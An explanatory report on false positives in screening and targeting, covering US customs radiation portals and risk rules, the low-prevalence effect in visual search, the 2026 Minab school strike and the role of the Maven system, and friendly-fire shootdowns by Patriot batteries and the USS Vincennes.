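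CBP has cut nuisance alarms by changing the portals' settings. The original settings were much the same everywhere and relied mainly on the total amount of radiation. From 2014, technicians adjusted each portal to its usual cargo and made more use of the limited energy information the panels provide. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016). The laboratory, which developed the settings, says they also detect threats better. That is plausible, because using more of the signal can reduce both false alarms and missed threats, whereas raising the threshold alone would have caused more misses.

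A fall in alarms isn't proof of improvement, because a portal that has lost sensitivity also raises fewer false alarms. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that panels degrade with age, that the portals can't alert staff to this, and that CBP hadn't carried out its fleet-wide assessment of panels since 2018. Some ports' written procedures also left out the routine check that a portal still responds to radiation. CBP has since ordered ports to include it.

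### The portal that was meant to fix the problem

In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security began work on the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, which was meant to identify isotopes itself. A truck full of granite would be able to drive through at 5 miles an hour without a second check. The department planned to spend $2 billion to $3 billion, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013).

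Congress doubted the portal was worth the money and blocked full production until the department could certify a significant improvement. Under the criteria the department set in 2008, the new portal had to send at least 80% fewer trucks with only natural radiation to secondary inspection. It also had to detect nuclear material at least as well as the old equipment, and better when harmless radioactive goods masked it.

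The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, a radiation detector for screening cargo, failed in field tests in 2009 and 2010. Cat litter and granite set off too many false alarms, and the portal sometimes wouldn't switch on or stay running for a full day. The Secretary of Homeland Security cancelled the programme in October 2011.

The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) questioned the evidence for the new portals. They were better than existing equipment at finding moderately shielded uranium, but worse at handling masked nuclear material. Each new portal would cost about $1.2 million over ten years, compared with $600,000 for an existing one.

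The committee also objected to how the department summarised its tests. Testers had placed radioactive sources behind different thicknesses of shielding and then averaged all the runs into one score. The committee showed the flaw with invented data, in which a detector always succeeds behind thin iron and always fails behind thick iron. Averaging all the runs gives this detector a score of 65%, while giving each thickness equal weight gives it 71%. The score therefore depends partly on how often the testers repeated the hard cases, and it is a poor guide to how the portal would perform against a smuggler, who can choose the thickness.

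When analysts ran data from the existing handheld devices through improved software, the results were sometimes better than the new portal's. The committee thought this cheaper option might be the best choice, despite the drawbacks of scanning a large container by hand.

The department later tried again with commercially available portals. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) reports a plan to cut nuisance alarms by up to 99%. By 2022, the replacements were producing more nuisance alarms in tests than the old portals, and CBP officials told GAO that the agreed requirement now allowed nearly twice the existing rate. The officials partly blamed a demand that the portals detect threats CBP considered improbable, but the office buying the equipment disagreed.

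CBP expected the extra alarms to take 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning per portal per day. Across the 216 planned portals, that is around 40,000 to 50,000 hours a year, equal to most of the 57,000 hours the new settings had saved. The department has since dropped a planned second phase of purchases, but it is still buying portals under the first phase and trying to reduce their nuisance alarms.

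### Did the risk scores work?

CBP's targeting rules determine which shipments officers must hold, so their errors matter at least as much as a portal's. In 2012 GAO found that CBP had introduced a new version of the rules in early 2011 without testing whether it was more accurate than the old one. The agency had compared how many shipments different versions would mark as high risk, and therefore how much work they would create. It didn't measure the new version's accuracy until 18 months later, and it had set no standard for an acceptable result.

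A high-risk score was weak evidence of a threat. Among examined shipments, the rules had scored as high risk 6.3% of those in which officers found a threat and 3.6% of those in which they found none. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75, compared with 90 for the vessel detector in the first section. If 1 shipment in 1,000 were a threat, a high-risk score would raise the probability of a threat to less than 2 in 1,000.

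These measures are easily mixed up, even on GAO's own summary page. The page describes them as the percentages of high-risk shipments that do and don't contain a threat, which would be precision and its complement, while the body of the report defines them as sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

The figures are weak evidence because nobody had ever found a real terrorist threat in a container. CBP had to count proxies instead, which were shipments involving materials or behaviour that resembled what it would expect from terrorists. The rules may be better or worse at finding terrorists than at finding these proxies.

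Second, CBP knew whether a shipment contained a threat only if it had examined that shipment. It examined nearly all the high-risk shipments but few of the others, so the rules appear to catch a larger share of threats than they did. However, officers picked some low-risk shipments because something else about them looked wrong. Those probably contained more threats than ordinary low-risk shipments, which makes the score look less useful than it was.

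CBP revised its procedures in May 2015. Programme managers must now compare a proposed set of rules with the existing one, and review a set if it misses a performance target for two consecutive quarters. GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented, but its account doesn't include the target or any later results.

Similar gaps remain for the imaging machines. In September 2025 GAO reported that CBP still hadn't clearly defined or reported results for two of its three key measures, which cover inspection rates and examinations of cargo. GAO told Congress in January 2026 that one of the goals behind them is to inspect all commercial vehicles and containers designated high risk, which an agency could do even if its risk score picked containers at random.

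### Why some searches have to be random

Suppose a million containers arrive, and CBP searches the 20,000 that look most suspicious and finds drugs in 200 of them, a precision of 1%. The number of drug shipments it missed could be 50 or 5,000, and searching more of the suspicious containers wouldn't reveal which.

Suppose officers also search 10,000 containers picked at random from the other 980,000, and find drugs in 10. That suggests about 980 missed shipments. The base rate is then about 1,180 in a million, and CBP's selection caught 17% of the drug shipments. Because 10 finds is a small number, the true share caught could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. The estimate also assumes that a search always finds the drugs. Even so, this rough figure is more useful than a count of seizures.

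CBP's Compliance Measurement Program selects shipments at random to check that they comply with trade and security law. Some ports also examined every seventh container unloaded from a ship. The consultants who designed CBP's accuracy measures used random selection as their baseline, since a targeting system that does no better than chance wastes effort. APHIS, the US plant and animal health inspectorate, sets sampling quotas for types of sea cargo such as perishables and Italian tiles.

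Random searches are much less help with nuclear weapons. If officers searched 10,000 random containers and found none, a standard rule of thumb says the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That would mean about 4,000 weapons a year, a number too implausible to be a useful limit. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million searches with no finds. For the rarest threats, CBP has to rely on proxies, staged tests and judgement.

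Any model trained on past inspections also needs random searches. If officers search only the containers the model flags, they never discover the smugglers it misses, and next year's model is trained on data with the same gaps. A trader who knows that some searches are random can't be sure of getting through by copying a low-risk shipper's paperwork.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

An officer reviewing cargo images may look at hundreds in a row with nothing illegal in them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, tested how this affects people by asking volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The pictures overlapped on a noisy background to imitate luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

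People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. This happens partly because people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. In a follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people could distinguish targets just as well but demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they made fewer false alarms as well as more misses.

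An officer who requires more evidence before concluding that a container holds something rare will be right more often. But, as with the thresholds discussed earlier, being right more often is the wrong aim when missing a threat does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

Frequent false alerts can lead officers to dismiss correct ones, even when they look carefully. Suppose software marks dark patches in container images, and only 1 in 50 of these marks has turned out to be contraband. An officer who has learned that the patches are usually machine parts or denser packaging will tend to interpret an ambiguous one the same way, and may dismiss it when it is contraband.

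Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the laboratory results apply. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty button presses. Later experiments with more complicated, luggage-like images still found many misses even when people could correct their answers. Cargo images are more like those images, and a container holds far more than a suitcase.

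Airports partly address this problem with software that inserts artificial images of weapons or other contraband into some real X-ray images and, after the screener responds, reveals that the item was a test. The method also works for cargo. Screeners see targets more often and learn at once when they have missed one. Supervisors also get an estimate of each screener's sensitivity, which real threats are too rare to provide. The 2007 experiments support this method, since short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert through later periods when targets were rare.

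Making screeners more willing to report a target also produces more false alarms, so officers would open more harmless containers. Screeners may also learn to recognise an artificial image by its edges or brightness, in which case the tests measure the wrong skill. The software can insert images of only the kinds of contraband in its library.

### What software could add

CBP has allocated more than $1 billion to new inspection systems, AI and related support, and Sabatino said that AI would reduce manual image analysis. As evidence that imaging works, she cited the 110,000 pounds of drugs seized in a year. She gave no error rates for the software and did not say how many searches found nothing.

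CBP's best reported result from its own machine learning is in radiation screening. The agency has added software to at least 60 seaport radiation portals to distinguish harmless goods from threats. Officials told GAO that the software had cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port, but they gave no figure for how many test sources the portals still detected.

Customs risk models can work well when the offence is common. *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) tested a model trained on import records to find fraud such as undervalued goods. About 2.2% of the test shipments were fraudulent. If inspectors had searched only the 1% of shipments that the model ranked highest, 92.7% of those searches would have found fraud. That implies the model caught about 41% of all fraudulent shipments, a far better result than CBP's terrorism rules achieved. But a false price is visible in the paperwork, and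 customs officers have many confirmed frauds on which to train a model, while no such collection of cases exists for nuclear smuggling.

Software that filters images before officers see them can increase the number of shipments missed. Suppose 1,000 of a million images show contraband, and the software passes on 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Officers then review about 51,000 images instead of a million, but fewer than 2% show contraband, so they might still miss 30% of the contraband images, as the volunteers did. In that case, the software would miss 100 shipments and the officers 270, for a total of 370, compared with 300 if officers reviewed every image and also missed 30%.

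A filter can only remove contraband from the images officers review, so any gain has to come from how officers use the time it saves. They could study each image for longer, but it would probably help more if CBP imaged many more containers. If CBP now images 2% of containers at random and officers find 70% of the contraband in those images, it catches 1.4% of all contraband. With the filter, the same staff could review the images it passes on from about 40% of containers and catch roughly 25%. CBP would then be limited by its imaging machines and the space for them, and Sabatino says space is already short at some ports.

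A second detector can also make alerts more trustworthy. Cazares takes the air-cargo screener described earlier, whose alerts are correct 15% of the time, and sends everything it flags to a more accurate and expensive machine. The second machine confirms 88 of the 90 real threats and only 25 of the 500 false alarms, so 78% of the final alerts are correct. The first machine contributes to this result by raising the base rate from 1% to 15%. The calculation assumes that the two machines' errors aren't correlated.

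### Who pays for a false alarm

The new radiation settings removed more than 230,000 alarms a year and saved officers' time worth over $10 million, so each false alarm had cost roughly $43 and 15 minutes of work. If a nuclear attack would cost $100 billion, a hypothetical but not excessive figure, spending $43 to check an alarm is worthwhile even if the chance of a weapon is one in two billion. This explains why CBP checks every confirmed alarm even though nearly all of them are false.

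That price includes only CBP's costs. Truck drivers also wait with their engines idling while officers check an alarm, which delays the trucks behind them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that 70% of sites with the new settings noticed safety improvements from less congestion.

A physical search costs much more, and the importer pays for most of it. Under US customs rules, importers pay to have goods prepared for examination and repacked, whether or not officers find anything. They also bear the losses if the delay spoils food or stops a factory. Because CBP doesn't pay these costs, it has less reason to count them when it sets a threshold.

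Small importers may also face more than their share of false alarms. Companies that meet CBP's security standards can join a trusted-trader programme, the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, which makes a search less likely, but small importers are probably less able to afford the paperwork. They also often share containers. If one shipment looks suspicious, CBP may examine the whole container, which delays the other owners' goods.

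## The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab that US intelligence records still listed as a military site. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A customs officer who doubts an alert about a container can open it and look, but a false positive on a target list has to be caught before launch, and nobody caught this one. Three senators cited the strike alongside the false cargo report when they asked for an inquiry.

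The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources are anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon hasn't published its own report, so most of what is known about events inside the military depends on those officials. Anyone can check the satellite images and the school's old web pages.

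### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m. on a school day, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to the provincial governor's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A UN fact-finding mission found that two munitions hit the school, one shortly after the other. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

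President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. But the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawk missiles, and the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of one striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. Bloomberg reported that a preliminary US review had found by early March that the United States was probably responsible.

There is no final death toll. The UN mission reported at least 156 deaths, Iranian state media reported 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 175 in March. The last figure may include deaths outside the school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* attributes it to Iranian officials and describes it as the number killed in Minab that day, when missiles also hit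 at least six buildings on the base.

ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives the highest count, 182 people, of whom 168 were students and 14 were teachers. ARY News may have mistaken the state media's total for the number of students. Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children is close to the UN's figure of about 120, reported in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

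### How the school stayed on the target list

The school's land had once been part of the military compound. By 2017, walls and entrances separated it from the base, according to Bloomberg's review of commercial satellite images. ARY News dates the barrier to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photos of its pupils.

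At least one US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. However, the analyst's remarks went into a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which the people who choose targets rely on. That database kept the old label.

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, was looking for first-day strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Centcom officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The Minab site was entered into Palantir's Maven Smart System as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other possible targets, and the system's output included it among the targets recommended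 for the first day.

The site then went through the rest of what the military calls the kill chain, which has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing that the site was a school, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But if they relied on the same record, they could easily all miss it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point about the reviewers, who had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

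### A record that had gone out of date

Most of the false positives described so far began with a detector or a person misreading current information. The Minab record was apparently correct when someone first wrote it, and it became a false positive when the building's use changed. Errors of this kind accumulate even if nobody makes a new mistake. If a fraction $r$ of listed sites stop being military each year, the probability that a record is still right after $t$ years without a review is

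$$(1 - r)^t$$

In the earlier invented example about ships, a strike required a probability of 98%. If 1% of sites change use each year, the probability that a record is still right falls from 100% to 98% in two years. If only 0.2% change, this takes ten years. The true rate for military sites is not public, and it surely varies, since a missile silo is much less likely to become a school than a building on the edge of a base. But a database that stores the date each record was last confirmed could at least show users which records are old. It isn't known whether Centcom's staff could see such a date for Minab.

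Even 98% would be too low a standard for a campaign of this size. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so if each had a 98% chance of being military, about 20 would not be military targets. The harm from a wrongful strike also depends on who might be inside. If striking a full school is 20 times as bad as the wrongful strike in the earlier example, the required probability rises to 99.9%.

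Better image recognition alone would not have fixed this. The analyst in 2019 had already noticed that the site had changed, as an excellent image classifier would have. That finding never reached the targeting database, and an algorithm's finding would not have reached it either if it had gone into the same unconnected system. Software that regularly compared new images with every listed target could have helped, but only if a mismatch suspended the target until someone resolved it.

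Satellite images also don't always show what a building is for. From above, a two-storey building beside a naval base could be a barracks, an office or a clinic. The painted playground at Minab was a strong clue, but many schools have no playground that is recognisable in a satellite image. The school's website was better evidence, and finding it required the kind of web search that customs targeters routinely run on importers.

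### What Maven did

Maven combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. It also classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Air Force Times. Before the attack on Iran, staff used it to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the Iran campaign. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, for the Minab strike. Both accounts can be true, because software can rank targets well and still place a mislabeled one near the top.

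No public evidence shows that Maven chose the school by itself. The military says that humans decide what to strike, and no published account contradicts this. But Bloomberg reported that the site "emerged" as a recommended target, which leaves open whether a person or an algorithm first proposed it for day one. It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this strike did not necessarily use it.

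Centcom has used Maven's image recognition in earlier strikes. In February 2024 its chief technology officer said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria, where US forces had struck more than 85 targets, according to Airwars. That software searches images for possible threats. The published accounts of Minab describe a different failure, in which the site was already labelled as a threat when it entered the system.

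The investigating officials told Bloomberg that some people at Centcom relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies.

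Staff may have trusted the absence of a warning, whereas automation bias usually means trusting an alert too much. Suppose that 1% of the records on a target list are out of date. If Maven flagged 90% of those, an unflagged record would have about a 0.1% chance of being out of date. If Maven checked nothing, the chance would still be 1%, but staff who believed it caught 90% of outdated records would underestimate that chance tenfold.

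Palantir's reply reasonably describes a contract, but it doesn't explain how Centcom's staff came to rely on a check that didn't exist. Several former senior US military officials now work for the company, and some have high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They may have been well placed to correct the misunderstanding, if they knew about it. Centcom could also have easily tested whether the check existed by entering a few deliberately outdated records and seeing whether anything happened.

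### The reviewers who were not asked

After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021 because of a misidentification, the Pentagon had built up teams to prevent civilian deaths. Their reviews included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, estimating who might be there and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. The reviews weren't mandatory, but they had become routine.

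Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staff across several of them fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team went from 10 people to one. Senators gave the same figure for Centcom in a letter and added that the Pentagon had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported this work across the military, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

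Reader Supported News' *Pete Hegseth’s Hostility to Battlefield Restraint* reports a smaller cut at Centcom. It cites a person familiar with the staffing, who said that the number of full-time staff fell by two-thirds and that some people returned to the work during the Iran campaign. The two figures may be from different dates or based on different ways of counting part-time staff.

General Erik Kurilla, who then led Centcom, was among several senior officers who had asked Hegseth to keep the programme, according to Defense One (2026), which also quotes a memo warning of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth argued that the programme and strict rules of engagement held soldiers back. Reviews do take time, and people can die because of the delay when a target is about to fire or move. But the Minab building had been in the database for years, so staff could have reviewed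 it long before the war.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed Minab before the strike. The officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning, so restoring the posts might not have been enough. Workload would also have been a problem. If a basic review takes an hour, one person would need 25 working weeks to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need two and a half.

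As Bloomberg notes, it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. A reviewer who looked only in the targeting database would have found the same false label. But mapping the civilian surroundings should include looking for schools, and this one had a website. Of the checks described, this was probably the most likely to add information from outside the old record.

### The UN finding and the US response

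In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding fits an error in the target list and rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base.

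The planners could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, an article on Antiwar.com, that the mission found the United States had acted recklessly and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The passage Anzalone quotes cites civil society groups, which thought the most likely cause was failures of verification, including outdated intelligence. Their view agrees with the account from Bloomberg's officials, but it adds less support than a second inside account would because the groups didn't have access to the military's internal records.

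The White House called the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission, a source of "unserious nonsense" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In AP's account, neither reply rebutted the evidence about the school. Centcom separately denied responsibility for Lamerd. The mission's report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's.

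Lawyers and investigators also disagree about whether individuals were at fault. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that the lack of precautions was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it is hard to deny that the targeting staff at least accepted the risk. Semafor's point that reviewers had little reason to doubt the label supports a more lenient view of the people involved late in the targeting process. Both could be partly right. A lawyer shown a target labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility" an hour before launch may have had no practical way to find the school. But whoever decided that old records didn't need to be rechecked had months to require a new check.

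### New checks in Maven

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

That is encouraging, but a count of catches doesn't show how well the check works without a count of misses. The new check is also a detector, with its own false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 target records were out of date and the check were as accurate as the air-cargo screener described earlier, it would flag about 59 records, only 9 of them outdated. That would be acceptable, because looking again at 59 targets is a small burden compared with striking a school. But one outdated record would still get through, and staff would have more reason than before to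 trust it because it had passed the check.

The result also depends on what the software can read. If it has access only to the targeting database, it may find nothing wrong with a record like Minab's, which could be internally consistent but nine years out of date. To catch the error, it would need access to recent images, public sources or the system where the analyst left the 2019 remarks. There is no public account of whether anyone has connected that system. To test the new check, Centcom could run it on the database as it stood on 27 February and see whether it flags the school.

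According to The Intercept, the Pentagon is also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm but has scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. The assistant could help a small team cover more targets. But past cases are the obvious material for testing it, and scrapping the records would make that testing harder.

### The unreleased report

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report on the strike. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the full investigation in March and told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. By September, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff they planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran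 school strike past November midterms*. In late November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, noted that the government still hadn't explained what caused the strike.

The report could answer several questions that the anonymous accounts leave open, including who first proposed the site, when anyone last reviewed its record, and what the staff who trusted Maven had been told about the system. Parts of the report may have to stay secret, since a full description of how the US military chooses targets would help its enemies hide potential targets, but the date of the last review would reveal very little.

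Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over its final report. The House version of the annual defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the bill in early December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The House provision has a weakness, because the 30 days start only when the report is complete, and in October the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing.

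## Aircraft misidentified by air defences

The outdated record behind the Minab strike sat in a database for years before anyone acted on it, but an air-defence crew may have about a minute after an alert to decide whether to fire. Official investigators have examined several cases in which air-defence crews shot at friendly or civilian aircraft.

| Aircraft | Who fired | What the crew took it for | Deaths |
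| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | US cruiser Vincennes | F-14 fighter | 290 |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | US Patriot battery | Anti-radiation missile | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | US Patriot battery | Ballistic missile | 1 |
| Two US Navy F/A-18s, December 2024 | US cruiser Gettysburg | Anti-ship cruise missiles | 0 |

All of these crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar station or ship sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. A valid military reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is harder to interpret. The target may be a missile, which has no transponder, or it may be a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, or the station or ship may have the wrong codes.

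### A Tornado returning to base

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. A Patriot battery combines a radar, computers and missile launchers. This battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

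The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's display then showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

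The crew also had an IFF result, but it added little to the computer's classification, which already depended on the missing reply. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but not Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and there was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission. Mode 1 might therefore not have helped either, although the board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

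The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

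If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting was dangerous when they believed a missile was about to hit them. A wider view of the airspace would have been a safer check. The board thought it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. However, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

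### A second aircraft ten days later

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to *Blue On Blue*, Riggs's (2004) report for a Dallas television station. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the US military took more than 20 months to release its investigation, which attributed the loss to mistakes by operators at two Patriot batteries. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their errors could easily be correlated, and they should not be counted as independent sources.

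Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a further mistake, in which a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In Scharre's account, the people involved thought they could still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and the false track was still active, so it fired as soon as the launchers became available.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The full report is classified, and the public summary omits how long the crew had in the F/A-18 case, but its figures show how hard the task was. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

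Suppose that 1 in 100 friendly aircraft fails to answer an IFF signal and that missiles never answer. A missile is then 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft. If the odds that a track is a missile start at 1 to 4,000, silence raises them to only 1 to 40, a probability of about 2.4%. If 1 in 10 friendly aircraft fails to answer, the probability is about 0.25%. The board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, including in many training exercises before the war, so the second figure may be more accurate.

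The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight profile. For an even chance that the object is a missile, the profile would have to be at least 40 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft, or 400 times in the worse case. A ballistic missile's steep, fast path might meet that standard if the radar measured it correctly. Broad criteria that a jet could match while descending to its own airfield seem much less likely to meet it.

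Patriot was still very accurate by most standards. It engaged all nine threatening missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in about 20,000. Nine of its 11 targets were therefore real threats, a precision of 82%. Because there were so few missiles, keeping the expected share of wrong targets to 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, which few tests could measure.

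Such a low error rate probably also requires several protections that don't fail together. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting safe corridors for returning aircraft and sharing more data among air-defence systems. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Either measure might have exposed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft came near the battery.

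The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which people can't make every decision in time, but only nine missiles arrived in 30 days. Crews can take longer over decisions when few missiles are arriving. The board expected future wars to include mixed attacks by missiles and aircraft, in which crews would have to use more judgement in less time.

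### The airliner that was climbing

More human control helps only if people read the data correctly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

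The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The recorded data showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. These findings come from the US inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and the defence secretary approved them in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

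The "F-14" label also came from human error. An operator reported a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. According to the inquiry, the operator's equipment was probably still sending IFF queries to the area around the airport after the airliner had left, and the operator attributed a reply from a military aircraft there to the airliner.

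After that, the crew tended to read new information as confirmation that the aircraft was hostile. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expect an attack unconsciously distort what they see to fit that expectation. The display made this easier because it gave the altitude as a number on a small screen without showing whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to remember earlier readings and compare them. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but the captain continued to treat it as hostile.

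The inquiry's explanation is plausible but not certain, because investigators can recover display data more easily than they can establish how a person read it. Later analysts have suggested that the system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data for the US aircraft instead of the airliner. If so, the system's design contributed more to the reported descent than the inquiry recognised.

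The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. It also quotes Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the captain "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight.

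Crowe's defence implies that the captain would fire unless someone showed that the aircraft was harmless. That can be rational for a warship under attack, but only if harmless aircraft can identify themselves. The Vincennes sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that an airliner would not normally monitor, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence of hostile intent. The civilian IFF code and the steady climb were better evidence of the aircraft's intent, and both were available on the ship.

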